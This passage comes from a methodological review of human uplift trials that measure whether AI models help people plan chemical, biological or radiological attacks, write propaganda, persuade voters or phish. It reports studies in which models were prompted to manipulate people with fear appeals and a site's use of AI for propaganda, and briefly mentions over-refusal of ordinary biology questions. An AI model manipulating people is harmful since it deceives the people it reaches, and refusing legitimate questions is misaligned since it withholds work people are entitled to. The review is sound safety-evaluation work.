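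Researchers can avoid most of this dispute by choosing one main measure in advance. Total accuracy would have been a natural choice for OpenAI. A significant result in a footnote is weaker evidence, because readers can't tell whether the researchers would have highlighted a different measure if that one had been significant instead. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety studies use lenient corrections and report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, so readers can see how much a verdict depends on the correction.

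### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. The table shows the smallest effect that a trial can detect with 80% power using one-sided tests, in standard deviations of the participants' scores.

| Participants per group | One test | 50 tests with Bonferroni correction |
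|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each of OpenAI's cohorts had 25 people with the model and 25 without it. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing the two groups in a cohort could reliably detect a gain of about 1.4 points with one test, or 2.3 points after correcting for 50 tests. The experts' gain of 0.88 points is well below both. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial could detect only very large effects.

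Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would have required a sample ten times larger. The team scores in their report give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1.25 to 0.80, so a measured gap of about 1.0 would have just reached significance. But if the real effect were 1.0, the measured gap would fall below that level about half the time. For 80% power, the real effect would have to be about 1.4 points. The tenfold figure is also optimistic, since a measured gap of 0.22 would need roughly 17 times as many teams to reach significance in a two-sided test.

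Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies to have at least 95% power. To detect a real effect of half a standard deviation with a two-sided test, a study would then need about 105 participants per group instead of 64. That may be feasible with students working for an afternoon, but it is much harder with teams of specialists working for seven weeks.

### Showing that uplift is too small to matter

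Researchers who want to claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift need an equivalence test, since a non-significant result can't support that claim. They choose a margin, the smallest gain that would matter, and then test whether the data rule out a gain of that size.

The usual method, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, uses two one-sided tests. The first checks that the effect is below the margin, and the second checks that it is above the negative of that margin. Both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. In a misuse study, the first test is enough, because only the upper limit matters. Making plans much worse doesn't make a model dangerous.

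RAND's trial does better on this test than its small size suggests. The upper end of its 90% interval is about 0.6 points, which is below a margin of 0.8 points, or 10% of the scale's range. With that margin and the usual assumptions, the trial rules out an average gain of 0.8 points, which is much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.64.

However, that result averages two models. Teams using one scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 below. For the better model alone, with only four teams in each group, the interval extends to about 1.6 points. A useful model might therefore have gone undetected because an unhelpful one pulled down the average. RAND also did not choose the margin in advance.

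Mouton and colleagues state that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but they also list as a key finding that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the models' capabilities. An equivalence test could have supported an intermediate claim, that the models they tested did not, on average, raise scores by more than a stated amount.

OpenAI's trial can't pass the same test. On a scale from 1 to 10, a margin of 10% of the range is 0.9 points. The experts' measured gain was 0.88, so any reasonable interval around it would extend past the margin. OpenAI nevertheless summarises the result as "at most a mild uplift". The data are compatible with a mild uplift but don't rule out a larger one.

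### Amazon's joint rule

Amazon's safety policy sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond public tools and research, as *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) explains. In their 2026 trial, Gupta and colleagues tried to turn that phrase into something they could test. The trial is far larger than its predecessors, with 527 participants across four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Participants had little or no relevant training. The researchers gave them a scenario and divided them into three groups:

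| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises it with the model |
| B | Writes a plan with a search engine | – |
| C | Writes a plan with the model | – |

This design estimates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the benefit of having the model while writing a plan from scratch, measured as the difference between group C's plans and the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan, measured as the difference between group A's two versions.

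Two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether it involved a model. If the scores within either pair differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, another expert joined that pair, so each plan received four to six ratings. Raters were told not to penalise brief bullet points if the plan covered the necessary steps, which should have reduced the advantage that OpenAI had noticed for longer answers.

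The main rule for material uplift requires a gain on at least one measure that is significant at the 5% level after Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of that measure's range. Both requirements must hold for generative and revisionist uplift alike.

Only the radiological domain passed. In the chemical domain, revising with the model improved operational scores but produced no technical uplift. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift.

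A minimum size is a sensible addition, because a very large trial can make a trivial gain statistically significant. The experts' gain in OpenAI's study would have missed this minimum by only 0.02 points. The radiological verdict is puzzling because the rule requires both a generative and a revisionist gain, but Gupta and colleagues report a significant generative gain in technical scores and mention no revisionist gain. Either they left the revisionist result out of their summary or they applied the rule more loosely than they wrote it.

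Requiring both kinds of uplift is also hard to justify. A model that greatly helps people write plans from scratch could be dangerous even if it is poor at revising them. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. Under the rule as written, a model with that pattern on every measure would be classed as safe, however large the gain.

### How strict the joint rule is

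Missed dangers are more likely under this rule than they first appear. Technical experts scored each stage of a plan on three measures, operational experts scored each stage on two, and each group also gave two estimates for the whole plan. A five-stage plan therefore has 29 measures, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the significance cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.0017.

In the chemical domain, the generative comparison had 45 plans in one group and 92 in the other. If scores on an 11-point scale had a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of exactly 1 point would meet the size requirement and have a p-value of about 0.006. That would be significant in a single test but not after the correction. The gain would need to be about 1.1 points to pass.

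The size requirement also applies to the measured gain, not the real one. If a model's real gain is exactly 1 point, chance will push the measured gain below 1 point about half the time. If two independent comparisons each have a 50% chance of passing, both will pass only 25% of the time. Having many measures partly offsets this, since success on any one is enough.

The minimum size is more meaningful when researchers compare it with the confidence interval. If the whole interval lies above 1 point, they have strong evidence of material uplift, and if it all lies below, they have strong evidence against it. If the interval includes 1 point, they can call the trial inconclusive. Amazon's rule has no inconclusive category, so an uncertain result counts as a failure to reach the threshold.

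### Weaknesses in the trial's design

The estimate of revisionist uplift mixes the model's help with the benefit of a second attempt. Group A had four more hours and a chance to notice its own mistakes, and no group revised its plans without the model for comparison. Suppose petunia instructions score 4.6 on the first day and 5.8 after revision with the model, but would have scored 5.3 after revision with a search engine. The apparent uplift is 1.2 points, but only 0.5 comes from the model.

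This makes the chemical domain's gain from revision hard to interpret. Bringing back half of group B for a second day with only a search engine would fix this. The generative comparison does not have this problem because it uses only first attempts.

Meta's cybersecurity study had a similar flaw. Its 62 volunteers did one exercise with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3. Practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was, yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no significant uplift. That bias makes the result a little more reassuring, unless the second exercise was harder.

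Another concern is that Gupta and colleagues averaged each plan's ratings and compared the averages without estimating how harsh each expert was. Each plan received four to six ratings, but a technical measure such as accuracy is usually based on only two of them.

In the chemical domain, 12 technical experts rated 182 plans, including the revised ones, and each expert rated about 30. If one expert scores 2 points too low, the average score of every plan rated by that expert and one other falls by 1 point. Suppose this expert rates 12 of the 45 plans written with the model and 12 of the 92 written without it. The group averages then fall by 0.27 and 0.13 points, so the measured uplift is 0.14 points too low. That is small compared with a threshold of 1 point, though several such imbalances could add up. A mixed-effects model with a term for each rater would have reduced the problem.

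Some details of the reporting are unclear too. The group sizes in the paper's table add up to 531, not 527. The difference is unlikely to change a verdict, but readers don't know which groups it affects. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts but gives a total of 67. These figures agree if the same 11 people served as technical experts in the radiological and nuclear domains, which the paper says largely coincided. The paper also calls the trial randomised, but when it describes how participants joined the groups, it mentions only an attempt to balance their experience with language models.

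### Thresholds without a comparison group

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model has crossed the overall threshold only if it passes the test of material uplift and meets three further criteria. For one criterion, experts rated whether the model's instructions reached the standard of a specialist teacher. The threshold was 10%, and between 19% and 69% of the instructions met the standard, depending on the domain. Another criterion required at least 70% of the plans made with the model to involve technical instruction from it, and at least 96% did in every domain. Every domain passed these two criteria easily, so they don't help to distinguish between domains.

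The remaining criterion is reliability. The researchers averaged the experts' estimates of the chance that a plan would reach the delivery stage and compared them with the share of recorded real plots or thefts that had got that far. The resulting thresholds ranged from 7% in the radiological domain to 55% in the chemical one. Chemical plans averaged 11%, well below their threshold, but that average would have passed in the radiological domain.

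A threshold based on past attempts is easiest to cross where real attackers have failed most often. It also compares an expert's 11%, which is an opinion about a written plan, with a historical figure based on what people did.

These three criteria use only plans made with the model, so they can help decide whether an uplift matters but can't show that one exists.

After the trial, Amazon changed the model's training and moderation, and Gupta and colleagues report that in a follow-up test it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The changes may well have worked, but a score retested because it was unusually high tends to fall even if nothing has changed, because luck usually contributed to the first result. Testing the old and new versions together, with the same blinded raters, would separate this effect from a real improvement.

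### Ratios and differences

The uplift ratio makes different trials look comparable. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 0.94 for RAND's trial, 1.15 for OpenAI's and 2.5 for Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 may have been far more helpful than the earlier models, but the ratios are weak evidence of this because each trial's scale limits how high its ratio can go.

RAND's internet-only teams averaged 3.52 on a scale that ends at 9. Even if every team with a model had written a perfect plan, their average would have been only about 2.6 times as high (9/3.52). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest uplift worth planning a study around. RAND's trial could not have found an increase that large, which would have required an average score of 17.6. A study designed only to detect a fivefold increase could also miss a doubling, which might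 matter a great deal.

Ratios also depend on whether researchers count successes or failures. If access raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, successes increase by a factor of only 1.06, while failures fall by half. The difference is 5 percentage points either way.

When the baseline is close to zero, one or two successes can make the ratio enormous. Suppose that none of 10 participants succeeds with a search engine and one of 10 succeeds with the model. The ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning. But if the model had no effect and one of the 20 people was going to succeed anyway, that person would be in the model group half the time. A result of 0 out of 10 is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so the true baseline may not be zero.

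The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which experts graded participants' work against 14 indicators. Eight of 10 participants in one group and nine of 10 in the other scored zero, so the median (the middle score) was zero in both. Two people scored above zero in the first group and one in the second, so the twofold difference depends on a single person. These results show that the task was too hard for nearly everyone, but they show very little about the model's effect.

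Reflection compared its model, Beam, with another model, and this kind of comparison can hide risk. The company rates Beam's effect on serious risks as "Limited", meaning that it adds no material risk relative to comparable models that anyone can download. This comparison is relevant to the decision to release Beam, because an offender could use one of the others instead. But if two models were equally dangerous, comparing them would show no added risk from either. Such comparisons could also miss a series of small improvements. If each of five successive models adds half a point and the threshold for each comparison is 1 point, none of them crosses it, although together they add 2.5 points.

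Researchers should therefore report both groups' results, the difference between them and its confidence interval, with the ratio as an extra. The difference is usually easier to relate to consequences. For example, among 1,000 attempts, a fivefold increase from 0.1% to 0.5% means four more successes, while a 1.5-fold increase from 40% to 60% means 200 more.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Ordinary research practice is designed mainly to prevent false alarms. OpenAI points out that in safety testing, a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. If researchers wrongly report uplift, a developer may delay a model or add unnecessary safeguards. If they miss real uplift, the developer may release a model that helps someone cause a disaster, and it can't recall the model once people have downloaded its files.

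How far this justifies looser rules depends on the costs. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models give dangerous uplift:

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a dangerous model | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of flagging a harmless model | 2% | 30% |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless models flagged | about 2 | 27 |

The loose rule catches four more dangerous models but flags about 25 more harmless ones. It is worth using if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe for a biological attack but much less obvious for forged student cards.

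However, a loose enough rule makes every model look dangerous. In this example, 27 of the 36 flagged models are harmless. Developers and regulators who learn that three in four warnings are false may start ignoring all of them, in which case the rule prevents no harm. Unnecessary safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as a biologist whose ordinary questions a model refuses to answer.

A two-stage procedure answers much of this objection. Researchers can use a loose rule in a small trial, then run a larger trial on any model the rule flags. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend keeping preliminary screening signals separate from confirmed findings. Larger trials are the only real way to reduce both kinds of error, because changing the cut-off reduces one by increasing the other. The developer can keep stronger safeguards in place while the larger trial runs.

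### Expert-graded trials in system cards

Developers now report some of these trials in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. The reported trials are often small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It seems to have left out older models, since OpenAI and Meta had both published trials in 2024.

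Gupta and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier studies, give this trial's ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both are uncertain because each group had only 10 people. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Meta had taken the lack of a significant result as a reason to judge the risk low. Anthropic's approach of being cautious without proof of safety is the better rule when a trial is this small and a mistake could be very harmful.

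Anthropic reported two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology laboratory protocols and one on planning in a catastrophic scenario. The virology trial mainly measured the number of critical failures in each protocol, so a lower score was worse for safety. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, gives an average of 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an article on an AI wiki, gives 11.6 for people with only the internet. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have prevented more than half of the critical failures, but no participant produced a complete protocol.

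The average shows large uplift, although the count of complete protocols shows none. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether a person who gets that close could fix the remaining failures. In the planning trial, according to *Section 2*, no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed in the graders' judgement. Like Amazon's rule, this test requires two conditions, but it applies them to individual plans, so it could flag a rare excellent plan that an average would hide.

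Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", because the model did not functionally replace rare experts.

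No rubric score corresponds directly to replacing a rare expert. A company can measure a 2-point gain precisely and still have to decide what it means for a well-funded team that lacks one specialist. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The latest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May 2026.

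## When the raters stand in for the people deceived

Unlike planning trials, studies of propaganda and fraud often do not need an expert's forecast, because the people an offender wants to reach are easy to recruit. Researchers can measure directly whether readers of a false article come to believe its main claim.

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads an article, then ask everyone how much they agree with its claim, without asking anyone to judge the article. Participants don't have to remember what they used to think, because the answers from people who didn't read the article show what the readers would otherwise have believed.

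This changes how researchers should treat some biases. If a reader comes to believe a claim because the article is long and assured, the study should count that as persuasion, even though a specialist who gave a plan extra points for the same qualities would be making a mistake.

### Convincing and convinced

Many studies ask people how convincing they find a message instead of testing experimentally whether it changes their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such answers proxies, as distinct from direct outcomes such as a change in belief. The difference matters for safety decisions. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion based mainly on how persuasive raters found its messages, without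 experimental evidence that the messages had changed anyone's attitudes.

There is some support for using ratings. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for unreliable measurement. But a correlation across people doesn't show that the better-rated message is the more persuasive one. Suppose three people read article A and three others read article B:

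| | How convincing, out of 10 | Shift in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Article A | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) |
| Article B | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) |

Among the six people, those who found their article more convincing mostly changed their views more, with a correlation of 0.83. But article B changes more minds even though article A gets better ratings. An uplift study compares articles, so it needs evidence about differences between articles, not just between readers.

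*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* relied on ratings itself and describes both sides of this dispute. It cites work by Ma and colleagues in defence of ratings, in which anti-vaping adverts that people had rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

Other direct tests are less encouraging. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a project that measured the effects of political messages experimentally, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Both groups did little better than guessing. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a comparison message. The team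 then tested how four messages affected people's intentions to follow health guidelines. All four worked better than no message, but none consistently worked better than a standard one.

These tests compared messages that competent people had written to persuade, and the messages may have differed very little in their real effects. Raters might still be able to tell a competent article from a hopeless one. Uplift studies of current models seldom need that distinction, so they should measure what readers believe.

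Counting a model's manipulative techniques is no substitute for measuring their effect on people either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to change people's views on public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read information cards slanted the same way. In the policy conversations, manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both versions persuaded more people than the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. A panel scoring the transcripts for manipulation would have considered the version instructed to use these techniques much more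 dangerous. In the investment task, however, that version did strengthen people's beliefs more often than the other.

Researchers can also replace the audience with a language model, which costs little and avoids misleading anyone. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of this general kind on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation among the eight tests with reliable scores was only 0.25. Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which the team scored as zero, so a model could rank low because it declined to manipulate anyone. The tests can't all be measuring one general ability to persuade, and none measured whether a person changed their mind.

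### Propaganda from GPT-3

The best-known experiment on machine-written propaganda used GPT-3, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each article, they gave GPT-3 the main point in a sentence or two and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, then had it write three new articles.

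In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics. They also said whether they agreed with the main claims on the four topics they had not read about. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
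| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| The same, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from the improved prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points compared with reading nothing. This effect is large, but it isn't uplift, because a propagandist without GPT-3 would still have published something. Compared with the original propaganda, GPT-3's articles did 3.9 points worse. For an organisation that already employs writers, GPT-3 therefore didn't make a typical article more persuasive. It could still have saved most of the writers' time, but the survey wasn't designed to measure that. For someone who can't write in English, the right comparison would be what they could write with a dictionary and a translation program, and the uplift might be considerable.

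The bottom row of the table probably exaggerates the advantage that a person and GPT-3 together seem to have over the professionals. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best articles, and some articles do well by luck. If readers were spread evenly over the seven articles on each topic, about 390 people read each one. Picking the highest of three equally persuasive articles would then add about 2 points by chance. The originals got no such boost because there was only one per topic.

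The improved prompt also contained the researchers' own wording of the claim, which the human propagandists had not seen, and the survey then asked people whether they agreed with that wording. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour GPT-3, and they point out that its articles were rated at least as highly as the originals for credibility and style. These ratings are reassuring about the quality of the prose, but they don't show how much the shared wording raised agreement.

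Finding an article credible is also different from being persuaded by it. Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, but 47.4% agreed with its claim after reading it. Evidently, some readers accepted the claim without trusting the article, or already believed it.

### Conversations with newer models

More recent experiments mostly test chatbots, which can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted British adults' political views 41% more than a static message from the same model did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. An evaluation that shows people only single messages may therefore underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

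Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with political videos in two experiments. In the first, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved Americans' views on benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.35. In the second, real campaign adverts on three issues did very slightly better than a newer Claude model. Neither experiment suggests that these chatbots gave campaigners much uplift per person reached.

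A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they compared AI with human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a frontier model, a human persuader or a control chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

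| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again. They reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, about 55 words per message instead of 294. The unrestricted AI also made about three times as many checkable claims per conversation as the restricted one. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much it can say in the time available.

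The experiment is useful to a campaign deciding whether to hire people or run a chatbot. It doesn't test people working with a model, a condition Vaccaro and colleagues want in every study, but a campaign could run the chatbot without human help. The canvassers may have had a harder time than usual because they had to type to strangers, so the result may not apply to conversations on a doorstep.

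Accuracy made little difference to persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Audience ratings of honesty would therefore have been nearly useless as a measure of deception.

### From belief to action

When the aim is to mislead voters, a false belief is close to the harm itself, but a fraudster needs the victim to act. Persuasion can affect beliefs and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Signing meant entering a name and email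 address on a separate website.

The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most and increased signatures the least, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

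The paper reports no evidence of a correlation between the two kinds of effect, with a coefficient of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The finding is a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but it doesn't prove that attitudes are uninformative.

AI had a similar advantage when real money was involved. In the last experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

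### How long the effects last

Three of these projects contacted people again later:

| Persuader | Time since exposure | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video, in Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Frontier models, against human persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
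| Human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

The shares depend partly on the scale. Chen and colleagues' 57% comes from an average of three questions. When they counted only whether people supported one of the policies, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so 38% of it remained.

After five to ten months, the frontier models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. A lasting shift of 2 points after one conversation is small, though perhaps enough to matter in a close election. It is also evidence against the common objection that participants in these experiments only tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people doing this would be unlikely to give the same answer months later.

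### A propaganda site before and after AI

All of these experiments were artificial, since researchers chose the messages and paid the audience. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real campaign. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. It copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, until 20 September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The date is fairly certain because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that named GPT-3.

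Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline leaves out the two months just before the change because output had dropped then, and including them would have made the increase look even larger. The range of topics also widened. Wack and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they describe it as almost double.

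To find out whether quality had suffered, they surveyed 880 American adults. Each read one of 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reported p-value of 0.513 implies a 95% confidence interval within 0.05 of zero. The survey therefore rules out a large change in credibility for these 20 articles.

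The comparison with earlier articles is unusual because the site had been stealing other people's professional writing, and a model could hardly be expected to give much uplift over that. The model did let the operators take a neutral story from a mainstream outlet, or one in Russian, and give it the slant they wanted.

### What the controls can rule out

DC Weekly's adoption of AI was not randomized, so Wack and colleagues used several statistical controls. One, a regression discontinuity analysis, checks for a sudden jump in weekly output when the site adopted AI. The jump was significant, which makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation. But output had slumped in the weeks just before adoption, so the analysis can't separate the effect of AI from whatever ended the slump. New staff or a larger budget could have arrived at the same time, and Wack and colleagues accept that they can't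 rule out such internal changes. Data from a similar site that did not adopt AI would have helped.

They also found more coverage of guns and crime after the change. Hamas had attacked Israel on 7 October, so the increase might have reflected the news rather than the technology. They controlled for how strongly each article related to Israel and Ukraine, and the increase remained. That rules out those two wars as the whole explanation, at least where an article mentioned them. But the site had also begun taking stories from Fox News, which may cover a different mix of topics, and this could explain the increase. The control variables are also post-treatment, because the operators were using AI to help choose stories.

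The survey's two groups of readers were comparable, but its two groups of articles differed in source as well as in how they were produced, so the effects of a weaker source and better prose could have cancelled out. The paper's intervals account for differences between readers but not for the chance that another ten articles would have done better or worse.

The survey also may not have measured the harm that mattered. The rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. One of these stories, about President Zelenskyy buying yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media accounts. A filler article can make a site look genuine without persuading anyone of what the article says.

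### Counting clicks

Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tries to get someone to follow a link, has an outcome that researchers can count without asking for opinions. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports the share of recipients who clicked:

| Emails | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Comparison emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
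| Fully automated with AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The automated emails drew no more clicks per email than the experts' emails, but they might give a lot of uplift to someone who could otherwise write only something like the comparison emails. Equal percentages are weak evidence of equal skill unless the groups are large. With 50 recipients in each group, for example, the confidence interval around a difference of zero would extend about 20 points either way. A click is only the first step of a fraud, and many people who click would stop before giving away a password or money.

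### Outside the survey

Almost all the persuasion experiments paid people for their attention. To estimate how much this matters, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large a political video's effect would be if it ran as an ordinary YouTube advert. The median answer was 14% of the effect in the survey, with a range of 1% to 60%. Getting people to talk to a chatbot was even harder. An advert on Meta's platforms offered $1 for a conversation, but fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw it wrote even two messages.

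From such figures they estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video adverts. This result depends on a lopsided assumption, which they acknowledge. They assume that the video keeps only 1% of the effect it had in the survey, the lowest expert estimate, while the chatbot keeps 100%. With the median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

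The samples are another weakness. Most participants were online workers who chose to take part, and people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger may respond differently. Results can also vary between countries. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

In most of the experiments, people heard from only one side. Outside the experiments, opponents would reply or try to discredit the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party made it 28% less successful at correcting false beliefs. If two equally capable chatbots argued opposite sides to the same person, the effect might be smaller still.

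These gaps mostly make the experiments overestimate real-world effects, but not measuring volume makes them underestimate those effects. Suppose a propaganda office switches from human articles to AI ones, with the effects that Goldstein and colleagues measured, and its output grows 2.4 times, as DC Weekly's did. Each article now persuades 19.1 readers in 100 instead of 23, so a study of individual articles would show negative uplift. But if every article attracts as many readers as before, the office persuades about twice as many people in total (2.4 × 19.1 / 23).

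That last condition is doubtful, because readers have limited time and extra articles may only split the same audience. Wack and colleagues counted the articles DC Weekly published, not how many people read them. To estimate the total effect, researchers would need a survey of what readers believed afterwards and records of who saw each article, which platforms and site owners hold.

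## What ratings can and cannot say about real-world uplift

Suppose the petunia trial finds a gain of 1.2 points, the raters agree closely, and the model is the only plausible explanation for the gain. A newspaper then reports that the model makes resistant petunias easier to engineer. Nobody in the trial has grown a petunia, so this claim depends on several assumptions. Specialists must be able to tell which instructions would work, and the task must cover the ways a grower might go about it. The participants must resemble real growers, and without the model those growers must use something like the trial's search engine. A claim about crime also assumes that offenders want to act, can get the materials and don't get caught first.

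Researchers can't test a dangerous plan by carrying it out, the way they could check the claim about petunias by growing some. The best available evidence therefore comes from trials that measured what people managed to do on safe substitute tasks.

### Measured results on a computer and in a laboratory

Three such trials in biology gave very different results:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
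|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 10 novices | 153 novices |
| Task | Biology problems on a computer | One harmless laboratory procedure | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Success with models | Just over 17% of answers | 3 of 5 people at the first attempt | 5.2% of people completed the core tasks |
| Success without models | About 5% of answers | 1 of 5 people | 6.6% of people |
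| Effect and 95% interval | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | None reported | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

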